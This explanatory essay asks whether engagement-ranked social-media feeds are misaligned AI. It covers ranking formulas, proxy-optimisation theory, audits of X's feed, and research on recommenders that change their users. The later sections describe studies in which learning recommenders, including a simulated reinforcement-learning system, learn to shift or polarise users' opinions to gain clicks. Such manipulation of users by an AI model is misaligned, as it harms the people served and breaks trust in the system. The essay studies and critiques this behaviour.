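# Do the harms of engagement-driven social media count as AI safety problems?

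## What is being disputed, and where did the comparison come from?

A social-media feed is the stream of posts or videos people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. There is far more material than anyone could look at, so software called a recommender system chooses and orders items for each user. Netflix and Amazon use the same kind of software to recommend films and products. On social media, the choice is based mainly on engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

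Two of critics' many accusations against these feeds matter here: that they turn supporters of rival political parties against each other, and that they harm children. Since at least 2017, some critics have also argued that a feed is an artificial intelligence pursuing the wrong goal, and so an early and very large case of the failure that AI safety researchers fear from more powerful machines. Other people reject the comparison, for reasons that sometimes conflict.

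### How a feed ranks posts

In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter showed people little besides posts from the accounts they followed. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person. Ranking by predicted engagement became central to social media only in the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He writes that in 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a formula in which engineers decided by hand how much a photo should count relative to text. Machine learning later took over most of those decisions.

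A modern feed first uses a quick, rough filter to cut the platform's posts down to a few hundred candidates, because scoring every post would take far too long.

A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, commenting on it, resharing it or watching it to the end. The model relies on patterns in how similar users responded to similar posts, not on a theory of what makes a post good. Its main input is past behaviour, which platforms have recorded in enormous quantities. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second clips on average and skipping half of what comes up, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

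Next the system combines these predictions into a single number. In simplified form:

score(user, post) = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability that the user takes that action)

The sum runs over all the actions that the platform counts. The model supplies the probabilities, but people at the company set the weights, and the weights matter a great deal. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score of this type, called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of favouring friends and family over brands and media. (It also adjusted the score for how close the user was to the poster.) By Narayanan's reading of leaked company documents, a reshare at first counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. Here is what a change of that size does to two invented posts, if a like counts 1 throughout and nothing else counts:

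| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshares at 30 | Score with reshares at 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 2% | 0.05% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.5 | 0.8 |

Post B wins under the old weights and loses under the new ones, although the user's predicted behaviour is identical in both cases.

The system then sorts the candidates from the highest score down and makes some adjustments. For instance, it breaks up long runs of posts from one account and may push down a post that another model has flagged as probable hate speech. It also tries out unfamiliar topics to see how the user responds. Finally, it logs what the user does, down to how long a video stays on the screen. Engineers use these logs to retrain the model, so what people click on affects what the feed shows them later.

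The details differ between platforms, but the basic design has lasted. YouTube ranks videos by expected viewing time. It stopped ranking them by clicks in 2012 because that had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. X released the code for its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. The documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the same sequence, in which the system retrieves posts, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and adds up the weighted predictions. The predictor is newer, and X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, the kind of language model that runs a chatbot.

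Narayanan gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. A company may want advertising revenue or loyal users, and perhaps also a healthier public life, but these goals are too broad to determine which of 300 posts a computer should show one person first. A like or a swipe provides feedback within seconds. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the actual goal. Ranking items to raise predicted engagement is called engagement optimisation.

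### Alignment and AI safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people mean it to pursue. Much of the dispute arises because this definition doesn't specify which people. The company that runs a feed, the person scrolling through it and the society around them may want quite different things from it. AI safety is the broader field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misalignment and from deliberate misuse. People also disagree about how much the field should cover.

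Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most popular AI textbook, traces the alignment problem to what he calls the standard model of AI. In this model, he told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, engineers write down a fixed objective and judge the machine by how well it achieves it. This causes problems because people find it very hard to write down exactly what they want, and the machine pursues what they wrote.

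When a weak machine satisfies its objective in a way nobody intended, it is a nuisance, and somebody notices the odd behaviour and rewrites the objective. AI safety researchers first worried about future systems because that remedy may fail with a machine more capable than the people in charge of it. Such a machine could satisfy its objective in ways nobody foresaw, and it would have a reason to avoid correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that is told to produce paperclips and turns the whole world into material for them. No machine was anywhere near that capable when these arguments took shape, so the subject was necessarily about the future.

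### From "Time Well Spent" to "misaligned AI"

The campaign against attention-grabbing design started differently. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, made a slide presentation urging the company to respect its users' attention. The presentation spread quickly among the staff, according to the Center for Humane Technology's profile of Harris, and led to a movement called Time Well Spent. Harris founded the Center, a non-profit, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando in 2018, according to its *About Us* page.

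By then, Harris had already compared social media to runaway AI. In *The End Game of AI*, a talk at Stanford in May 2017, he reminded his audience that people in AI safety were trying to prevent a runaway paperclip maximiser, and told them "we already built a runaway AI" (Harris, 2017). He said it was steering what two billion people thought, and nobody noticed because the companies called it a news feed. Russell published his own version of the comparison two years later.

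Harris's favourite image was a chess program that plays against the user's mind and sees 20 moves further ahead. Engagement rates fit this image badly. Narayanan reports that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. Engineers also don't build psychologists' insights about human weakness into the ranking model. Narayanan does think the systems are powerful and sometimes dangerous, but he thinks their power comes from finding what will hold a large crowd or a particular niche, much more than from outwitting any one person.

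In June 2019 Harris gave the broadest version of his diagnosis in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. He argued that addiction, polarisation, false news and teenage suicide were parts of one system of harms caused by the race for attention. He called it "human downgrading". He cited both trends and striking cases: severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls had risen by 170% between 2010 and 2017, and YouTube had recommended anorexia videos to girls who watched videos about diets. Such evidence can justify alarm, but it can't show that political hatred and teenagers' distress share one cause, so the two accusations need separate tests.

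Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out the same year and gave the comparison academic backing. In the passage reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he admits that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but says they matter because they directly influence billions of people. He argues that an algorithm which maximises clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and he blames the result for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Russell was using the feed as a small-scale demonstration of a worse catastrophe, whereas Harris saw the feed itself as the catastrophe. One early reader, in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that algorithms could change users in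 principle and asked for evidence that they already were. Also in 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that people concerned with alignment should take up practical work on recommender systems.

The comparison reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama directed by Jeff Orlowski. In it, Harris says that people picture AI as the Terminator and miss that "AI already runs today's world right now". The film shows how far his target had moved from designers to algorithms. He recalls that his presentation at Google criticised some fifty young designers in California, whose decisions about notifications would reach two billion people. In the dramatised scenes, the villains are algorithms, which actors play as operators in a control room. They auction a teenage boy's attention and draw him into political extremism to keep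 him online. When one of them wonders whether the feed is good for him, the others say no and carry on. The film also includes a few remarks that count against the comparison. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, Justin Rosenstein, co-inventor of Facebook's like button, observes that political polarisation exists "in spades" on cable television, which also sells its viewers' attention to advertisers.

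The Center for Humane Technology had used fears about future AI to explain what was wrong with feeds, but when chatbots arrived it began using feeds to explain what might go wrong with AI. In its March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, which has since had 3.6 million views, Harris described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI (transcript at The Singju Post). Raskin uses the same phrase in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *The death of consensus reality*. He describes a feed as a "curation AI" that was very unsophisticated and misaligned with what was best for humanity, and says that maximising engagement was enough to make it destructive.

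The most prominent person to adopt the idea is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He had called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs" in a social-media post, and he repeated the point in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, while explaining the alignment problem. He wrote that solving it means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and added in brackets that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He argued that their algorithms are superb at keeping people scrolling and clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but work by exploiting something in the brain that overrides the long-term preference.

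Altman's example is narrower than the definition it illustrates. He defines alignment by what people want collectively, but his example is a conflict within one person, who scrolls tonight and regrets it tomorrow. This fits a teenager's compulsive use fairly well but polarisation much less well, because a partisan may enjoy an angry feed and stand by it on reflection, while the damage falls on everybody else. Narayanan makes a related point about election misinformation, whose consumers "may actually love it". Somebody could therefore fully accept Altman's example and still have no view on whether feeds that divide a country are misaligned.

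Less than four months after the essay, Altman (2025) announced that OpenAI was launching Sora, a social app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. The company acknowledged the danger at the same time, and the Associated Press headlined its report *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (O'Brien, 2025).

### Three questions that run together

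People who argue about the comparison are often answering different questions. One is the empirical question of whether the harms are real. It has two parts, because ranking by engagement might damage children's health without making partisans hate each other, or the reverse.

The harms of engagement-driven social media are alignment failures only if they come from a system that effectively pursues an objective different from what the relevant people want. A cigarette is harmful, but people don't call it misaligned, because it does exactly what its maker designed it to do. Whether the harms of social media count as alignment failures therefore depends on who the relevant people are.

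Whether alignment researchers should spend time on these harms depends on how many other people are already working on them and whether anything learnt from feeds would help with more capable systems.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone could consistently hold that feeds are plainly misaligned, because they are optimized for clicks that users regret, but that they do little damage. Someone else could believe that feeds seriously harm children and blame companies for knowingly selling a bad product, in which case the remedy lies with legislators and courts. A feed could also be an excellent place to practise alignment research even if its harms turned out to be small.

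Harris, Raskin and Altman argue that social media feeds are misaligned AI already acting on billions of people. Russell sees them as a mild preview of what more intelligent systems with badly chosen objectives would do. Sceptics about the harms say nobody has shown that feeds are a major cause of polarisation or teenage distress, and some add that newspapers and television once provoked the same alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, calls the example helpful but argues that feeds are "clearly aligned to the companies in question" and not to the user's longer-term interests. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that the example gives the wrong impression, because his main fear is that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal, short-term or long-term. Vendrov and Nixon think people who care about alignment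 should pay attention to feeds, while their opponents think there are few such people and they should focus on more dangerous systems.

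## How can maximising engagement give users what they do not want?

Engagement is only a proxy for what companies and users want, but it can still be a reasonable target. People mostly click on things that interest them, so a feed that ignored clicks would probably please them less. Theorists have tried to work out when a reasonable measure becomes harmful because a computer pursues it hard. Other researchers have compared real feeds, mostly on X, with what users say they want.

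### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that acts for that person. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can't write down everything that matters, so the objective they give the machine covers only some of the attributes. The machine raises its score step by step as far as it can, taking resources from the attributes the objective omits.

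In an invented example, a user gets three things from a feed: entertainment (a), news of friends (b) and useful information (c). The user has 12 units of attention to divide among them, so a + b + c = 12. The feed's value to the user is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of the same thing adds less than the one before. The system rewards only entertainment, and news of friends and useful information share the remaining attention equally.

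| Entertainment (a), which is also the proxy score | Friends (b) and information (c), each | True value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

Until a reaches 4, the proxy is a good guide, because the user had too little entertainment. After that, each gain in the score makes the user worse off, and by a = 8 the user is slightly below where they started. An engineer who watched only the score would see steady progress even during this decline.

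In the example, the neglected attributes can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.46. The general result is worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed and incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whatever the starting point or optimisation algorithm. The proof also requires, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition.

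The paper applies the model to content recommendation. Its hypothetical designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only revenue and quality in the objective because they are easier to measure. As the system optimises this objective, starting from a chronological or random feed, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

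We can't tell from this where on such a curve a real feed sits. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy and that the machine optimises it to the limit, and both assumptions fit feeds badly. Facebook's engineers changed their proxy when they cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revision as a remedy. They show that a person who keeps updating the objective to reward whatever matters most at the moment can get steady improvement, so long as the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Their other remedy is to stop the machine from altering anything the objective omits, which is difficult when nobody has a list of the omissions. The theorem is therefore about an objective that people set and then leave alone, and its warning applies to a feed to the extent that nobody at the company measures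 what the score misses or has a reason to act on it.

### When people choose what they don't want

Even a platform designed only to make its users happy could give them what they do not want, because it has to infer what makes them happy from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

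In their model, a user looks at one post after another, and two parts of the mind share control. With probability p, a post appeals to impulse, and the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise reflection decides. After each post there is a probability q that the user still has a good reason to be there. While that reason lasts, a post is worth v on average, and every post costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness". They obtain:

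expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second term covers the part after that, when the user has had enough and keeps scrolling anyway. It adds to engagement and subtracts from the benefit. With invented numbers, v = 3 and W = 1, the results look like this:

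| Content | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span: q = 8/9, p = 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish: q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still: q = 0.8, p = 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly beyond that: q = 0.8, p = 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform measures only how many posts the user views. Two changes to the content both lengthen the session from five posts to nine, but one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by 40%. In the last row, the user foresees that a visit would do more harm than good, so doesn't open the app. A company that kept making its content more moreish would therefore see engagement rise until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

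In the model, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The paper compares this to a host refilling a bowl of salad. But maximising engagement can also fail users without any lapse of self-control, because a long series of instructional videos may hold people longer than a short one that would have answered their question.

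Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's real preferences are those of the reflective self, and they leave out everyone except the user. So their model, like Altman's example, fits compulsive scrolling much better than polarisation.

One experiment suggests that what people want in the moment differs from what they want on reflection, and that software can predict the difference. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on the answers, then recommended one article each to 6,488 new participants. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually want, others got the one they would ideally want, and a control group got one at random. The main comparison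 covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions picked different articles. Of those offered the article they were predicted to actually want, 52% chose to read it, against 40% of those offered the ideal choice. People offered the former also enjoyed it more, rating it 4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale, but rated it lower on whether it had left them better off, at 3.20 against 3.91. People were also willing to pay about a fifth more for a service that catered to their ideals.

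The two kinds of recommendation differed in content. For example, the system that aimed at people's ideals was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance than a story about a paternity scandal, while the system that aimed at their actual wants was more likely to recommend the scandal. However, each person read only one article, and some may say that an article on personal finance did them good because they feel it should have.

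### From one user to a whole platform

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) tries to extend the argument from individuals to society. She defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. She calls it "functional" because the system works as its engineers designed it, and the harm can occur without anyone intending it.

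Lerman proposes three mechanisms. First, fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and easier to predict, so a model that learns from behaviour learns mostly about reactions. Second, people's behaviour supplies the data that determines what they see next, and this feedback can make small early differences grow large. (Feedback might also change what people want, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.) Third, when millions of people use such a system at once, their combined reactions produce outcomes that none of them chose, such as hostility between groups or a false impression of what most people think.

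Lerman's clearest evidence for the feedback mechanism comes from an experiment called MusicLab, in which people listened to unknown songs in a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, the most popular songs differed between otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. The list wasn't personalised and involved no machine learning, so feedback alone was enough to produce these results. This supports Lerman's argument but makes it less specifically about AI.

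She concludes that more data and better predictions won't help, because a system that predicts reactions perfectly will only optimise for the wrong target more effectively. Transparency won't be enough either, since people who know why a video is hard to resist may still find it hard to resist. Her argument depends on the target being wrong. In the salad case, better prediction of engagement would serve the user.

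Lerman also argues that the feed causes both polarisation and the distress of teenagers. It promotes posts that provoke anger at political opponents, and it also promotes idealised bodies and lives that provoke envy. Harris told the Senate something similar in 2019, and Lerman adds a mechanism. But the paper is conceptual and reports no new data, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental illness.

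### Audits of X

If feeds exploit reactions that people don't endorse, we would expect users to say they don't want what the ranking promotes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The newest-first feed served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

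The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What the participants rated | Effect of the algorithm compared with newest-first |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
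| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose (+0.06), which counts against the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want. But that is a very small gain for a system that, according to Twitter's internal experiments, made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, users preferred what they would have seen with no algorithm.

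The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also sampled the feed at a single moment, and a reader's feelings just after a tweet may not last. Only longer experiments can show whether ranking changes political attitudes over weeks or months.

Two later audits compared X's feed with users' broader values, such as caring, tradition or pleasure. Both used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values and had language models judge which values each post expressed. A team mainly from Michigan, Stanford and MIT published the earlier audit, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues), in September 2025. The team built a tool that let people re-rank their own X feed with a slider for each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 users, they tested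 whether people could tell the re-ranked feed from X's version without labels. People correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time when the researchers ranked by one value the person held strongly, and 63% of the time when people set the sliders themselves. Guessing would have given 50%.

The findings about X itself come from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. Pleasure and novelty were the values most strongly present in their feeds, and values with a personal focus scored 4.14 on average, compared with 1.55 for those with a social focus. Ranking posts by people's own settings produced an order almost unrelated to X's, with a mean correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

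Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to mean that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want in their feeds. That is fair, but a correlation near zero means that X's order was unrelated to users' values, not opposed to them. A random order would score about the same. A feed full of pleasure and novelty also doesn't show that the algorithm put them there, because people may well follow entertaining accounts. And pleasure and novelty are two of the three values that the language model labelled slightly less accurately than a typical human.

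*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford-led study of 715 American users, balanced to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. It attracted attention in August 2026, although its data date from September and October 2024. For each user, the researchers examined posts from followed accounts to find which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They then compared the ranking of those values with the user's own ranking in a questionnaire.

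Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of +0.302. The values that the algorithm favoured had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (+0.037), so the finding of misalignment held up only for Democrats.

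The values also differed from those in the 2025 study. The algorithm was more likely to let through posts that expressed obedience to rules, the security of society or tradition, and less likely to let through posts about caring. The two results are compatible, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured what was in the feed while Epstein and colleagues measured what the algorithm added or removed. But because the values differed, the two studies together don't prove that X promotes hedonism.

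Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain why an algorithm trained on people's behaviour would favour values they don't hold. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.070). People often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replies to a post out of annoyance would therefore unintentionally prompt the algorithm to show them more posts like it.

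The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 replies. They call for causal tests of the mechanism and more data. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the announcement by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study show the opposite.

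404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. But he said the feed no longer favours replies as it once did. According to Bier, X had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X published no data with the claim. If he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe the feed, and X did roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend by revising the proxy after noticing its effects.

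### Can anybody measure alignment?

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender has objected that talk of aligning such systems means little without a way to measure alignment. The engineer argues that people would certainly rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones, so in a basic sense the system is already aligned. Few users rate what they watch or adjust any controls, the engineer adds. The engineer also asks whether, if Netflix followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled, that would prove they never really wanted Netflix.

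The engineer is right about the random baseline. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, both kinds of personalised recommendation beat a randomly chosen article on every measure. But that is a very low standard, and the studies above offer several ways to set a higher one. Researchers can ask users about each post, as Milli and colleagues did, or compare the feed with a questionnaire about values. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. In their model, the excess is exactly p/(1 − p), the unwanted part of the session. Companies already do some of this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to surveys about individual posts, use the predictions in ranking, and can keep more users by doing so.

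Cancellations are a harder case. The engineer argues that because Netflix depends on subscriptions, it has a reason to provide what people think is worth paying for. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this, because its users decide whether to visit by reflection, not impulse. If people leave a service that follows their stated wishes, that is real evidence against those wishes. But staying is much weaker evidence than leaving. In the invented example above, the user whose net benefit had fallen from 10 to 1 kept using the platform and looked like its most satisfied user.

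The objection still has some force because different measures give different answers. Milli and colleagues found that users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest posts, while Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm tended to work against users' values. Some of the difference may be due to changes at X between 2023 and 2024, but people can also enjoy a feed that doesn't reflect their values. Anyone who calls a feed misaligned therefore has to say what they compared it with.

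### When stated preferences mislead

People's statements about what they want are fallible, as their clicks are. People may give an answer that sounds respectable, or one that doesn't predict anything they do. Their values are a particularly indirect guide to what they want from a feed. Someone can rank caring for others first on a questionnaire and still open X for jokes and football. Among the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.39 between a person's values and the values they chose for their feed.

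The labels are uncertain as well. *Whose Values?* (2025), which describes the labelling method that Epstein and colleagues used, treats the values in a post as depending partly on the reader. Across 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people, a single reader differed from the average of the others by about one point on a scale from 0 to 6. The language model that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used came slightly closer to the average than a single reader did, but averaging the labels hides the disagreement between readers and does not resolve it.

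None of these audits set out to study children, and it isn't obvious that a 13-year-old's considered preferences should decide what a feed shows. If a girl says on reflection that she wants more videos about dieting, few parents would want the system to show them to her.

In politics, people may sincerely want things that are bad for others. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per user by whether the user wanted to see such tweets. The new feed contained less anger and partisan hostility, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common. A platform would have more tweets to choose from and could probably have found some civil ones from the other side. Still, Ziv Epstein, lead author on the 2026 study, told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become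 "value echo chambers", a prospect he called "very scary".

Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that followed users' stated preferences but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Users hadn't asked for the tie-breaking rule; the researchers added it because they thought it would be better for public debate. They could not have learned that by surveying users about what each wants to see.

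## Do feeds learn to change people so as to predict them better?

A feed can serve people badly without changing them, for instance by showing them posts that they click on and regret. In *Human Compatible*, Russell goes further and claims that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to make its users more predictable, because it can reliably find posts that predictable people will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If he is right on both points, the algorithm will learn to make its users more extreme, even if nobody at the company cares about politics.

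Russell has since put this more cautiously. In an interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that algorithms send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", but he attributed the claim to mathematical models and said that the companies keep the facts secret. In written testimony to the US Senate, which his Berkeley centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he based the claim of manipulation on "theoretical analysis and simulations", and the only research he cited for it was a simulation study he had co-written. He based the link between extreme views and predictability on "common sense". He also complained that the companies' secrecy prevents large-scale experiments.

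A platform earns nothing from predictability alone, because someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable. The argument holds only if people become predictable in a way that produces more clicks, and if becoming politically extreme is one of those ways.

### What a system would need

A feed could learn to change its users to get more clicks only if three conditions hold. Recommendations must affect what people like. The system's objective must count later clicks, not just the response to the post it is choosing now. And the system needs enough data to distinguish the effect of its recommendations from the other things that change how people click.

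The second condition separates one-step systems from those trained by reinforcement learning. A one-step system scores each post by the user's predicted response to that post. A system trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward over a whole sequence, so it may take an action that brings less reward now if it leads to more later.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a user clicks on familiar posts 50% of the time and on posts about some niche subject 30% of the time. After ten niche posts the user acquires the taste, and from then on clicks on 70% of them. Over T posts, where T is at least ten, the expected clicks are:

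familiar posts only: 0.5T

niche posts only: 10 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (T − 10) = 0.7T − 4

| Posts shown (T) | Clicks, familiar only | Clicks, niche only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 24 |
| 100 | 50 | 66 |

Changing the user earns more clicks only when T exceeds 20. A one-step system would never start, because a 50% chance of a click on the first post is better than a 30% chance. A reinforcement learner that gives little weight to future rewards wouldn't start either. Such systems usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor, and over an unlimited series of posts the niche policy does better only if a click on each post counts for more than about 93% of a click on the post before.

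A one-step system could still produce the same new taste by accident, without ever having learned that tastes can change. Feeds try out unfamiliar topics, and if this user happened to see ten niche posts, 70% would then beat 50% and the system would keep showing them.

The niche subject could be birdwatching. The arithmetic favours extremism only if extreme tastes bring more clicks than moderate ones, and finding out whether they do requires studying people.

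### Incentives that engineers don't see

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning program will use an opportunity to change the people it makes predictions about. They call the incentive to do so present if changing people would improve the program's score, and revealed if training would lead the program to change them, given enough capacity and experience. A one-step design is meant to keep the incentive hidden.

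They built very small tests to see whether it stays hidden. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In each round it can gain half a point, but doing so loses it a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always take the half point, and with ordinary training it did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to give up the half point, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. Even without population-based training, a standard method called Q-learning, also set to ignore future rewards, kept giving up the half point in three of five runs.

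Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed that predicts which article a user will click on. Showing simulated users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. At the same level of accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when accuracy was below that.

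The simulated audience also tended to shrink to a single type of user. A feed can predict better by driving away the people it predicts badly. The remaining audience could then look more extreme even though nobody's views had changed.

Companies add their own outer layer of selection when they test rival versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one that retains the most users. If one version did better because it had changed people, the test would favor it, even if its ranking model looked only one post ahead. This is an analogy, and nobody has shown that such tests have selected for changing people. But a company can't rule out the problem just by pointing to a one-step model.

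### Programs that polarise simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make the charge of manipulation precise. They trace the causal paths from a recommendation to the system's reward. Some run through the user's recorded clicks, as the designers intend, and others through the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could gain reward by shifting those opinions. The system "exploits" it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second test matters more because a system can have influence over opinions without having learned to use it.

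In their simulation, a program makes 30 recommendations in a row to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A user on the strong left starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans keener on their own side's articles, and they capped the chance of a click at 75%.

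With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify who they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use either strategy on the centrist. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in its training.

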